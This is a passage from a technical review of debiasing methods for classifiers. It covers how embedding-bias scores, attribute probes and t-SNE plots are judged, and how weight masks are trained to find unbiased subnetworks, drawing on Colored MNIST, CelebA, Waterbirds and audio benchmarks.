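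The bound requires a finite C_2, which exists only if something keeps the scores bounded, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit. The sample term is also large for small groups. Since the gap on the left can never exceed C_2, the bound is informative only if the sample term is smaller than C_2. With ten groups per class and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 43 images in every group, but Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.995 has on average fewer than three per bias-conflicting pairing. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which makes the sample term 0.73 C_2. Le and colleagues count 1,102 blond men in CelebA, which makes it 0.16 C_2.

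The bound also limits only how large the gap between groups can be, so a high alignment loss doesn't imply a large gap. For example, the embedding (y, 10b) has an alignment loss of 20, but a head that uses only its first coordinate treats all groups alike. A low loss doesn't imply that the embedding is useful, since an encoder that maps every image to the same point has a loss of 0 and no gap but can't classify anything. Raw values from two networks are also hard to compare, because multiplying the embeddings by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten changes the alignment loss but not the predictions.

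### Attribute probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on frozen embeddings to predict the spurious attribute. High accuracy on held-out images shows that the attribute can be read from the embeddings. Like purity, probing requires unbiased data, because at ρ = 0.995 a probe can predict the colour correctly 99.5% of the time from embeddings that contain only the digit. Restricting the probe to one class helps only if the colours within that class are balanced. Otherwise, a probe that always predicts the usual colour would be right 99.5% of the time.

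Probe accuracy indicates little about distances. The embeddings (10y, b) and (y, 10b) both allow a perfect probe, although only the second is misaligned.

Mutual information expresses the same idea without committing to a particular classifier. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(u;v)=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\,\log_2\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Mutual information is 0 bits for independent variables and 1 bit for two identical fair coin flips. Zhang and colleagues estimated I(z; b) and I(z; y), the information that the embedding z carries about the attribute b and the class y. Exact mutual information does not depend on distances, since no reversible transformation of the embedding changes it. Both two-number embeddings above carry 1 bit about y and 1 bit about b. An estimate that relies on a limited classifier would also reflect how easy each label is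 to extract, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' estimates differ so much between class and attribute.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze ResNet-18 encoders trained on CelebA hair colour with six methods, trained a linear probe for gender on the validation images and tested it on the test images. Accuracy was between 90.6% and 93.4% for all six. They then retrained the encoders with an extra penalty, which requires gender labels, on the distance between the average embeddings of men and women with the same hair colour. Probe accuracy fell to between 61.4% and 86.6%. The lowest accuracy is not far above the roughly 58% that a probe would get by always answering "woman" on the test split of Le and colleagues. Deng and colleagues caution that they did not correct the raw accuracies for the gender balance or for the correlation with hair colour.

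They also ran a test that is closer to practical use. They trained a new head for hair colour, rather than a probe for gender, on the frozen encoder, using the original biased training data. This shows how the encoder's geometry affects a head trained in the ordinary way. One of the six encoders came from GroupDRO, a method that uses attribute labels to minimise the loss of the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with its own head but 40.7% with the new one, compared with 40.0% for an encoder with standard training. GroupDRO had apparently left the encoder about as vulnerable to biased data as standard training does. With the extra penalty, the new head on the GroupDRO encoder reached 64.1%.

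### Dependence of the predictions on the attribute

De Moura Matos and colleagues define bias by the network's output. With ŷ for the predicted class, they call a network biased with respect to b if, on unbiased test data,

$$I(\hat y;b)\neq I(y;b)$$

On such data, class and attribute are independent, so the right-hand side is 0 and the criterion reduces to whether the predictions carry any information about the attribute. In the invented example with 3s and 8s from the first section, the predictions carry 0.79 bits about colour and 0.004 bits about the digit. With perfect accuracy, they would carry 0 bits about colour and 1 bit about the digit.

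Almost every network would fail the inequality if it were applied literally, because an estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly 0. With ten classes, ten colours and 10,000 test images, predictions that are independent of colour give an estimate of about 0.006 bits on average, so some threshold is needed. De Moura Matos and colleagues use the criterion as a definition and judge their networks by accuracy.

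The criterion also misses errors that depend on the attribute without favouring a class. Suppose a network classifies red digits correctly but swaps 3 and 8 when the digit is green. It answers 3 for half of the red images and half of the green images, so I(ŷ; b) is 0, even though accuracy on green digits is 0%. A milder version is plausible in Corrupted CIFAR-10, where some kinds of damage may make objects harder to recognise without pushing the predictions towards any class. Computing the information within each true class, I(ŷ; b | y), would catch both cases. It is 1 bit in the example with swapped digits.

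De Moura Matos and colleagues connect the output to the embedding by attaching a second head that predicts b. If this head is perfect, the information about b in its predictions is an upper bound on the information about b that the main head can use. They turn this bound into a loss for training the mask. The bound can be very loose. For the embedding (y, 10b) and a main head that uses only the first number, the bound is 1 bit, but the main head's predictions contain no information about b. If the second head is imperfect, the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

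### Directions between group averages

Deng and colleagues propose two scores that use only average embeddings, or centroids. Both assume an attribute with two values, here 0 and 1. Let μ_c be the centroid of class c, and let w be the vector of length 1 that points from the centroid of all images with b = 0 to the centroid of all images with b = 1. The first score, IBMI (Inter-class Bias-alignment Metric Index), is

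$$\text{IBMI}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\langle\mu_c,w\rangle\big)}{\lambda_{\max}(S_B)+\varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the variance of the class centroids along w. The denominator is their variance along the direction in which they vary most, plus a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. IBMI lies between 0 and 1. With two classes, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the line joining the class centroids and the line joining the attribute centroids.

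Deng and colleagues warn that IBMI confounds the attribute with the composition of the data. Suppose the embedding encodes the digit but not the colour. At ρ = 0.99, the average embedding of red images still differs from that of green images, because most red images are 3s and most green ones are 8s. The vector w then points from one digit to the other, and IBMI is 1, the worst possible value. In runs with their penalty, IBMI could rise towards 1 even as the embeddings of men and women within each class moved closer together.

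Unbiased data remove this error, but IBMI can still miss differences in distance. If the attribute shifts every class by the same vector, IBMI on unbiased data equals the squared cosine of the angle between the class shift and the attribute shift, regardless of their lengths. The embeddings (10y, b) and (y, 10b) both score 0, although the first separates the classes ten times as far as the attribute groups and the second does the reverse. At ρ = 0.99 both score about 1. IBMI on unbiased data therefore measures the overlap between the class and attribute directions, that is, how much a linear head that follows the class direction will also pick up the attribute.

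The second score, W-IBMI, compares centroids within each class:

$$\text{W-IBMI}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\big\|\mu(y=c,b=1)-\mu(y=c,b=0)\big\|^2}{d}$$

This avoids the problem with the make-up of the data, and ordinary scatter within a group largely averages out. But W-IBMI depends on scale. Doubling all embeddings quadruples it, even if a head with halved weights makes the same predictions, so Deng and colleagues advise against using it to compare architectures. It also measures only differences between group averages. If the red 3s lay near their centroid and the green 3s formed a ring around the same point, W-IBMI would be 0, but a non-linear probe could still tell them apart. In practice, even a linear probe can often separate groups when W-IBMI is low. With the penalty, W-IBMI for the encoder with standard training dropped from 0.090 to 0.001, but the gender probe was still right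 80.0% of the time. Deng and colleagues add that their penalty is almost the same formula as W-IBMI, so a low score after training with it mostly confirms that the optimiser minimised the penalty.

One test modifies the embedding by subtracting its component along w, while leaving the head unchanged. It then compares how much accuracy changes for images with b = 1 and for images with b = 0. A large difference suggests that the head was using that direction. The plots show only the absolute difference, so they don't show which group gained or lost accuracy. On correlated data, the subtraction also removes class information.

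### What each score tests, and whether it predicts accuracy

The earlier distinction between an attribute that is readable, one that dominates the distances and one that the head uses sorts the measures as follows, assuming unbiased test data:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Purity, with as many clusters as classes | Whether the attribute dominates the distances |
| Purity, with many clusters | Whether nearby images share a label |
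| Alignment loss, W-IBMI | Dominance, but only the S_y side of it |
| Probe for b, I(z; b) | Whether the attribute is readable |
| I(ŷ; b), subtraction of w | Whether the head uses the attribute |
| New head trained on biased data | Whether a future head would use it |
| IBMI | Overlap of the class and attribute directions |

Only the comparison of S_b with S_y tests misalignment directly, and purity with few clusters comes closest to it among the published scores.

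The evidence that such scores predict worst-group accuracy is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet-5 networks on coloured digits, with five classes and five colours, at increasing values of ρ. The alignment loss rose as worst-group accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped sharply once the embedding was estimated to contain more information about colour than about class, even where information about class remained high. These results don't show that a score could rank networks trained on the same data, because a higher ρ would be expected to worsen both the geometry and the head.

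Comparing four versions of the paper's training method at a fixed ρ is a harder test. The version with the lower alignment loss had the higher worst-group accuracy in five of the six pairs on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In the Waterbirds exception, one version had a lower loss than the other (6.22 against 6.67 in the paper's units) but also lower worst-group accuracy (82.2% against 86.1%). Estimated information about the attribute was a slightly better guide, correctly ranking all six pairs on Waterbirds and five on CelebA. These networks are a favourable sample, since the training method was designed to pull same-class groups together.

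Measures that include the head should do better. In their paper on embedding regularization, Park and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against the terms of their error formula, which combine the distance between groups with the direction of the head's weights. As the formula predicts, accuracy was lower when the attribute term was larger, and higher when the class term was larger. They don't report how strong these relationships are.

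The results of Deng and colleagues allow a broader check, though their experiments were not designed for this purpose. The table below covers the six ResNet-18 networks on CelebA. The first accuracy column uses each network's own head, and the second uses a new head trained on biased data.

| Training method | Own head, worst group | New head, worst group | Gender probe | IBMI | W-IBMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
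| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% | 0.404 | 0.090 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7% | 44.8% | 90.6% | 0.681 | 0.298 |
| DebiAN | 64.4% | 45.4% | 92.8% | 0.513 | 0.154 |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 91.9% | 0.502 | 0.063 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 93.4% | 0.609 | 0.037 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% | 0.466 | 0.074 |

DebiAN alternates between training a network to detect biases and training another to unlearn them. Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. DFR keeps an encoder trained in the standard way and fits a new head to data balanced across the groups.

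Across these six networks, worst-group accuracy with the original head has a correlation of 0.06 with probe accuracy, 0.15 with IBMI and −0.47 with W-IBMI. For the ResNet-50 networks in the same paper, the correlation with IBMI is −0.34 on CelebA and −0.26 on Waterbirds, and the correlation with W-IBMI is −0.53 and −0.47. The correlation with W-IBMI has the expected sign each time, but with six networks it would have to be beyond about ±0.8 to be significant at the 5% level. IBMI is also noisy. The standard training and DFR encoders were both produced by standard training, in separate runs, but their scores differ by 0.1, more than the difference between standard training and GroupDRO.

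A better score might predict worst-group accuracy more closely, but any measure of the encoder alone is limited because accuracy also depends on the data used to train the head. With the same embeddings from an encoder with standard training, worst-group accuracy was 83.3% when Deng and colleagues trained a new head on balanced data and 40.0% with a head trained on biased data.

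## What two-dimensional plots of the embeddings show

The main evidence that a mask can realign an encoder without changing any weight is one plot in the pruning paper by Park and colleagues. It shows coloured test digits grouping by digit after the mask is applied. The plot was made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. The strength of this evidence depends on which properties of the original embeddings t-SNE preserves.

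### How t-SNE places the points

Given embeddings z₁, …, z_N, t-SNE looks for points u₁, …, u_N in the plane that have the same neighbours. It first turns distances into probabilities. From the position of point i, the probability of picking j as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\big(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

Each point has its own width σ_i. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i until 2 to the power of H_i equals that number, where H_i is the entropy of point i's probabilities in bits. Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. If 30 points each have probability 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Common settings are between 5 and 50.

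Combining the two directions gives one value per pair, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2N. The counterpart in the plane uses a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\big(1+\|u_i-u_j\|^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\big(1+\|u_k-u_l\|^2\big)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm then moves the points step by step, often from random starting positions, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

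$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The t-SNE loss weights each pair of points in proportion to p_ij, so drawing two close neighbours far apart increases the loss a lot, whereas drawing two distant points side by side increases it only a little. t-SNE therefore preserves near neighbours fairly well, within the limits of two dimensions.

t-SNE does not preserve the distances between clusters. A point 20σ_i away has a similarity of e⁻²⁰⁰ before normalisation, and a point 200σ_i away has e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both are effectively zero, so the layout can't reflect the difference. The similarity curve used in the plane also widens gaps. In the original space, similarity falls to half its maximum at 1.18σ_i and to a hundredth at 3.03σ_i. In the plane, leaving normalisation aside, it falls to the same levels at distances of 1 and 9.95. A distance ratio of 2.6 therefore becomes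 a ratio of about 10, which makes clusters look more separated than they are.

t-SNE plots also don't preserve the size or density of clusters. If a well-separated cluster shrinks to a tenth of its size, the widths σ_i of its points shrink by the same factor and its probabilities stay the same, so nothing in t-SNE's objective makes the plotted cluster smaller.

These losses matter because misalignment is a statement about distances between groups. Take the embeddings (10y, b) and (y, 10b) from earlier, the first well aligned and the second badly misaligned. Add a little noise, and plot 500 images from each of the four groups at perplexity 30. Every image finds all its neighbours within its own group, so both encoders produce four islands, in an arrangement that depends on the random start. The two plots look alike even though S_b is −0.98 in one case and 0.98 in the other. (Starting from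 the two directions of greatest variance, rather than at random, keeps some of the large-scale arrangement.)

The plot can show misalignment only when neighbourhoods extend beyond a single group, which depends as much on the number of points plotted as on the perplexity. Colored MNIST has 100 combinations of digit and colour. With 10,000 balanced test images, there are 100 per combination, so all 30 of an image's nearest neighbours can come from its own combination. With 1,000 images, there are only ten per combination, so at least 21 of the 30 must come from other combinations, and the plot can show whether these share the image's colour or its digit.

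### The plot of masked digits

Park and colleagues took an encoder trained on Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.995 and embedded unbiased test images at three stages: after ordinary training, after masking (with no weights reset or fine-tuned), and after fine-tuning the surviving weights. The figure shows each stage in two panels, one with the points coloured by the spurious attribute and the other by digit.

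They describe the first-stage embeddings as misaligned along the spurious attribute, and the middle-stage embeddings as well aligned with the digit. They infer that removing spurious weights can correct the geometry, and that fine-tuning can then improve generalisation further.

The plots use unbiased images, so a grouping by colour can't be mistaken for a grouping by digit. The same points are also coloured twice, so a reader can check them against both labels. But the paper doesn't give the perplexity, number of points or number of runs for the figure. It also reports no measurement for the middle panel, and the appendix gives no accuracy, purity or similarity for the masked encoder at this stage.

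In the main results, unbiased accuracy at ρ = 0.995 rises from 62.36% with standard training to 93.41% with the complete method, including fine-tuning. These figures probably belong to different networks from those in the plot, because the plot appears in the subsection whose Colored MNIST experiments use plain stochastic gradient descent. Park and colleagues report no accuracy for that optimiser at ρ = 0.995, so even the outer panels may have no matching figure.

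The uncorrected network's 43.10% accuracy with this optimiser at ρ = 0.99 helps interpret the first panel. If the network classifies every bias-aligned digit correctly, it must also classify about 37% of the bias-conflicting ones correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. That share is presumably lower at ρ = 0.995. Even so, an encoder that groups digits by colour in the plot may already contain considerable information about their shape. The mask would then be uncovering a distinction that was already present, which is all a mask could do without new weights.

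The middle panel is reasonable evidence that the mask changed which images are near neighbours, and it suggests that the change carries over to new images. The mask was learned with a loss that pulls together training images of the same digit in different colours, and only 249 training images were bias-conflicting, so success on the training set alone would have meant little. The panel can't show how large the improvement is or whether the embeddings still contain colour.

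### Faces grouped by gender

Le and colleagues drew similar plots for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Their t-SNE plot shows how a network with standard training embeds the training faces. Blond and non-blond faces are separated, and within the non-blond class, young people and people with beards occupy different regions, although training used no labels for age or beards.

The overlap between blond hair and women in this plot is weak evidence, because the two nearly coincide in the training data. The division within the non-blond class is more convincing, but it may look cleaner than it should. To make the plot easier to interpret, Le and colleagues discarded every face with more than one of the three attributes female, young and bearded. In the test split, at least 62% of women are also labeled "young". If the training faces are similar, the plot omits most of the women,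 along with many faces that might have filled the spaces between the groups.

A later figure avoids the correlation between hair and gender by showing only non-blond test faces, which are almost balanced, with 14,415 women and 13,391 men. The paper does not name the projection method for this figure. The figure compares a network with standard training, one corrected with the pruning method of Park and colleagues, and one corrected with the method that Le and colleagues propose, which trains a mask to break up the clusters in the original embeddings. The faces are grouped by gender in the first two networks and mixed in the third.

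These panels do not isolate the effect of a mask. Le and colleagues pair them with the accuracies of the complete methods, which include fine-tuning. Worst-group accuracy is 49.7% with standard training, 73.2% with the earlier method and 89.7% with the new one. The earlier method improves worst-group accuracy by more than 23 points even though the embeddings stay sorted by gender, which seems contradictory at first.

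The accuracies for each group resolve most of it. They come from a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the same task:

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 50.2% |
| Earlier pruning method | 75.9% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 81.8% |
| Cluster-based method | 90.5% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 91.2% |

The earlier method improved accuracy for blond men, who do not appear in the plot. Among non-blond faces, the gap between men and women fell only from 20.4 to 16.8 points, and accuracy for women dropped slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if the correction had mainly made the network more likely to predict "blond". With the cluster-based method, the gap is 0.3 points. The plots therefore agree with the accuracies for non-blond faces. The worst-group score gives a different impression because it measures only the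 group with the lowest accuracy, and that group changed.

The plots from the two papers don't contradict each other either, since one shows digits after a mask alone and the other shows faces after a competing team ran the whole method. Le and colleagues suspect that the method fails on faces because it relies on misclassified images to find the bias-conflicting ones. Gender is easy to learn, so a network can classify many faces correctly for the wrong reason even early in training. The face plot is compatible with this explanation but isn't a test of it.

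### Sounds with a changed background

The same kind of picture appears in audio. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes target sounds such as coughing with backgrounds such as thunderstorms, which are 8 decibels quieter than the target. It tests few-shot classification, in which a system must recognise new classes from very few labelled examples. Each test has five classes, with one or five labelled recordings per class and ten unlabelled ones to classify. In the matched condition, the labelled and unlabelled recordings of a class share their backgrounds. In the shifted condition, the backgrounds differ and may overlap with those of other classes.

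In the t-SNE plots, when the backgrounds match, the recordings form fairly tight clusters, with the unlabelled recordings close to the labelled ones of their class. When the backgrounds shift, the unlabelled recordings lie farther from the labelled ones and the classes overlap more. Accuracy also fell, from 71.94% to 61.17%, with a small convolutional encoder, five labelled recordings per class and a classifier that picks the nearest class average.

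Comparing two conditions for the same method is a useful control, which the digit and face plots lack. But the samples are small. A test with five labelled recordings per class contains only 75 sounds. If each panel shows a single test, a perplexity of 30 would make each neighbourhood span about 40% of the points.

The plots also don't show how the embeddings moved. Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured this in the original space and concluded that a change of background mostly shortens the embedding and leaves its direction intact, though in a deeper network, ResNet-12, the direction changes as well. A t-SNE plot based on ordinary distances can't distinguish a change in length from a change in direction. The distinction matters for a correction because scaling every embedding to length 1 removes only differences in length.

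The accuracies support this explanation only in part. With the small encoder and five labelled recordings, the accuracy gap between matched and shifted backgrounds was 12.65 points for an ordinary linear classifier and 5.97 for a cosine version that ignores embedding length. However, the cosine version was less accurate in both conditions, scoring 59.23% on shifted backgrounds against the linear classifier's 63.14%. Its gap was no smaller on ResNet-12 (11.21 against 10.84) and slightly larger on each of four large, frozen pretrained encoders, so length can't fully explain the gap for those encoders.

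### A mixed plot can hide a readable attribute

Le and colleagues conclude from their mixed plot that the corrected network is independent of the attributes shown, but a plot cannot establish this. Suppose images of one digit, half of them red and half green, have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the size a ResNet-50 produces. Every number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and colour shifts the average embedding by 3 along a single direction. A linear probe using only this direction would identify the colour 93% of the time.

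Colour barely affects the distances between embeddings, because each distance also includes the differences along 2,047 irrelevant directions, which a probe can ignore. Two images of the same colour are typically 64.00 apart, and two images of different colours 64.07. Among 1,000 such images, about 55% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours share its colour, compared with 50% by chance. t-SNE uses only these neighbour relations, so the colours would look thoroughly mixed in its plot.

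An attribute disappears from a t-SNE plot when the other variation in the embeddings is much larger. Small variance alone does not hide it, because if the other 2,047 numbers barely varied, t-SNE would shrink its widths σ_i to match, and the same shift in colour would split the points into two separate clusters. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance drops every other direction, so a feature that the network of Lampinen and colleagues classified perfectly could be invisible in it.

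Real encoders can behave like the example, as Deng and colleagues found when a probe could still predict gender after they applied their penalty. Le and colleagues report no such probe for their network and leave it to future work to determine what information the subnetwork retains.

Their accuracies suggest that the embeddings in the mixed plot still contain information about age. The corrected ResNet-18 classifies 92.8% of young non-blond faces correctly but only 81.4% of older ones. With standard training the figures were 87.5% and 90.9%, so the gap is now larger and favours young faces. If the embeddings of young and older non-blond faces had the same distribution, any head would be equally accurate on both, apart from sampling error, so age or something correlated with it must still affect the embeddings. Grey hair may be the cause, since a network could easily mistake it for blond.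 In that case the remaining information would have more to do with the task than with a spurious shortcut, but a plot coloured by age could not establish that either.

### What a sound figure needs

The digit plot would be more informative if it used the same number of test images for every combination of digit and colour, stated that number, and kept the same images and settings at all three stages. It would also help to show both colourings, as Park and colleagues did. Repeating the plot at several perplexities, some below and some above the number of images per combination, would show whether the grouping depends on neighbourhood size.

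t-SNE and network training each depend on a random seed. Rerunning t-SNE on the same embeddings tests only the layout. Testing whether masks reliably realign the encoder requires training several networks, learning a mask for each and plotting all the results.

Most importantly, each panel needs accompanying numbers: the similarities S_b and S_y, the result of a colour probe, and the unbiased accuracy of the existing head. Only the probe requires further training, and it is just a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings already computed for the plot.

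## Searching for a subnetwork among frozen weights

The mask in the digit plot keeps or switches off each of about 1.3 million weights. The number of possible subnetworks has nearly 400,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. Gradient descent cannot search them directly either, because it works by small adjustments and each weight must be either on or off. The usual solution is to train the probability of keeping each weight.

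### Training on/off switches

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed the version that Park and colleagues and Le and colleagues later adopted for spurious correlations. Every weight w_i gets one trainable number, its logit l_i, and the sigmoid function turns the logit into the probability of keeping the weight:

$$\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

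A logit of 0 means a probability of one half. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at a keep probability of 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2. (Le and colleagues describe setting the logits themselves to 0.9, which would be a probability of 71%.)

Each training step draws a random on/off value for every switch. A random draw has no useful derivative, so the Gumbel-sigmoid trick moves the randomness into noise that it adds to the logit. For each weight, it draws two numbers U₁ and U₂ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

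$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

The switch is on if s_i exceeds 0.5. With a logit of 2.2 and a temperature τ of 1, the draw U₁ = U₂ = 0.5 gives s_i = 0.9, so the weight is kept, while the draw U₁ = 0.2, U₂ = 0.9 gives s_i = 0.37, so the weight is removed. Because of how the noise is distributed, the switch is on with probability σ(l_i) at any temperature. Lowering the temperature only pushes s_i closer to 0 or 1.

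The network then runs with a hard value b_i, but the gradient calculation uses the soft one. This is the straight-through estimator:

$$b_i=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\big]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

The bracket marked "stop" counts as a constant when computing derivatives. The value of b_i is therefore 0 or 1, while its derivative is that of s_i. For a loss L, the logit receives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial (w_i b_i)}\cdot w_i\cdot\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}$$

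The product of the first two factors estimates how much the loss changes when the weight is included. If the estimate is positive, including the weight raises the loss, so gradient descent lowers the weight's logit while the weight itself stays frozen.

Csordás and colleagues require hard values because a soft mask could rescale weights, which might create a function the network did not already have. A simpler variant, which they trace to earlier work on multi-task learning, leaves out the noise. A switch is on whenever its logit exceeds a threshold, and the straight-through gradient updates the logit as before. De Moura Matos and colleagues multiply the temperature by a factor below 1 every few passes over the data until it reaches a set minimum. Without noise, a logit of 1 gives a soft value of 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1, so the soft mask approaches a hard one as training goes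 on.

The task loss alone does not favor removing a weight that neither helps nor hurts performance. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, α times the sum of all the logits. The penalty pushes every logit down at the same constant rate, so a weight survives only if the task loss counteracts it. After training, they keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half and delete the rest. Most probabilities end close to 0 or 1, so this rounding changes little.

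Park and colleagues write the penalty with absolute values, α·Σ|l_i|. The plain sum pushes logits towards "off", whereas the absolute value pulls them towards 0, the dividing line between on and off. It therefore raises the logits of weights that are already switched off.

### Single weights or whole units

A switch can control one weight or a whole unit, such as a hidden neuron or a convolutional filter. A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs needs 10,000 switches for its weights but only 100 for its output units. Csordás et al., Park et al. and Le et al. mask individual weights, and De Moura Matos et al. mask filters.

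Masking weights is more precise than masking whole neurons. If a neuron adds a signal about shape to a signal about colour, switching it off loses both, while a weight mask can cut the colour connection and keep the shape connection. Csordás and colleagues make a similar argument for masking weights, noting that two functions can pass through the same neuron but compute with entirely different weights.

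The drawback is that a weight mask has many free parameters. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.995, it has over 5,000 switches for every bias-conflicting training image, so it could in principle memorise those images much as the weights can. Park and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty and the fresh random mask at every step make memorisation unlikely.

Choosing among fixed weights is itself a powerful form of training. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) reached 91.9% accuracy on MNIST by masking hidden units in a network with random weights. *Fair Scratch Tickets* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) likewise searched for fair subnetworks without training any weights. Finding a good digit classifier inside a colour-biased network therefore does not prove that ordinary training produced it.

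### Masks that isolate a function

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks keep different functions in different weights. They trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. Then they froze its weights and trained one mask on additions and another on multiplications. The masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones, and the multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. When a feedforward network with the addition mask received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers.

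In a second experiment, the network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, through separate inputs and outputs. With a mask for the first sum, a feedforward network scored 100% on that sum and 1% (chance) on the other. Inverting the mask, which kept only the weights it had removed, gave 94% on the second sum and 20% on the first. The network had evidently learned addition twice. This offers hope of removing a reliance on colour without damaging the rest of the network, but it also raises the possibility that a network recognises red 3s and green 3s with different weights.

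Two further experiments bear more directly on spurious correlations. In one, Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one class left out. Accuracy fell sharply on that class but barely on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which often share their blue background. The mask had apparently removed weights that identified the object and kept weights that responded to the background, whereas a correction should do the reverse.

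The other experiment used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. Csordás and colleagues first trained on the full range of commands, so the weights could handle all of them. They then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in one of them the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for that move. The search removed weights needed for these combinations because the restricted data could be fitted without them. Training data in which colour nearly always predicts the digit are restricted in much the same way.

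### Modular Risk Minimization

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind *Correct-N-Contrast*, applied these masks to spurious correlations in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They trained on coloured digits from two sources. Every digit in the first source had its usual colour, as did 90% of those in the second, where the rest had random colours. If the sources were equally large, ρ was about 0.95. A network with standard training correctly classified about 58% of the test images, which all had random colours.

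They froze this network and split the randomly coloured images in half. They trained one mask to recognise digits and another to recognise colours on the first half, then tested the digit mask on the second. The digit mask generalised well, so they conclude that even a heavily biased network contains an unbiased subnetwork. In the first layer, the colour mask spread over more of the weights than the digit mask.

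This is evidence about frozen weights, but the search used thousands of labelled images in which colour was uninformative, which would not be available in a real correction. Someone with such images could also use them to fit a new head.

In what they call the oracle experiment, Zhang and colleagues no longer kept the weights frozen. They again used unbiased images to find a mask, but then reset the remaining weights to their values before any training and trained them on the biased data. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains small subnetworks that train well from their original starting values. The oracle subnetwork beat the full network by a wide margin on randomly coloured digits and matched it on digits with biased colours. The advantage disappeared when they gave the subnetwork new random starting values instead.

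Sparsity alone did not produce the benefit. Random masks with the same number of weights, or with the same share in each layer, stayed below 60%. Similarly, when Park and colleagues removed 90% of the weights with GraSP, a standard pruning algorithm, unbiased accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.95 fell from 45.66% to 44.21%. Le and colleagues did find that randomly masking half of a network's weights made it rely less on horizontal position in a toy problem, where that position was nearly enough to classify points from two crescents. But the network's weights had trained under those masks, so the result is weak evidence of what pruning does to a network that is already trained.

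The practical method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), drops the unbiased images. It has three steps:

1. Train the full network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Freeze the weights and train a mask on the same biased data, using cross-entropy plus the sparsity penalty.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values and train them again on the biased data.

MRM needs no attribute labels, but its third step retrains the weights, so none of its published accuracies were measured with a mask on frozen weights.

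Zhang and colleagues report these unbiased accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard training | MRM | Standard training on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 57.75% | 72.98% | 99.03% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 43.74% | 54.85% | 72.37% |
| Objects on scenery | 37.29% | 39.44% | 56.46% |

MRM closed 37% of the gap to unbiased training on the digits and 39% on the coloured backgrounds, but only 11% on scenery. The scenery gain of 2.15 points is smaller than the 2.74-point spread reported for standard training. MRM also improved a network trained with GroupDRO, from 78.25% to 85.53% on the digits.

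Zhang and colleagues use a linear example to explain why a search on biased data can find an unbiased structure. The example, which Park and colleagues later used, has one invariant input and D spurious ones. The spurious inputs match the accuracy of the invariant one only when many of them are combined, so a classifier limited to two inputs should pick the invariant one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best such classifier makes no errors in training or testing. A classifier that combines all the spurious inputs also has almost no training error, but it is wrong half the time on unbiased data. It has a larger margin, which means the training samples lie further from its decision boundary, and gradient descent tends to produce classifiers with large margins. The sparsity penalty is meant to counter this tendency.

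### Why biased data may mislead the search

Park and colleagues, in the pruning paper, doubt that the penalty is enough. Their Theorem 1 applies to the same linear example and has three premises:

- The training data have p above ½, and the test data have p equal to ½. The spurious inputs are independent of one another once the class is fixed.
- A linear classifier has trained for a limited time. Its weights are positive, and α_i, the ratio of the i-th spurious weight to the invariant one, has not shrunk to 0.
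- The mask keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and the i-th spurious weight with probability π_i, independently of everything else.

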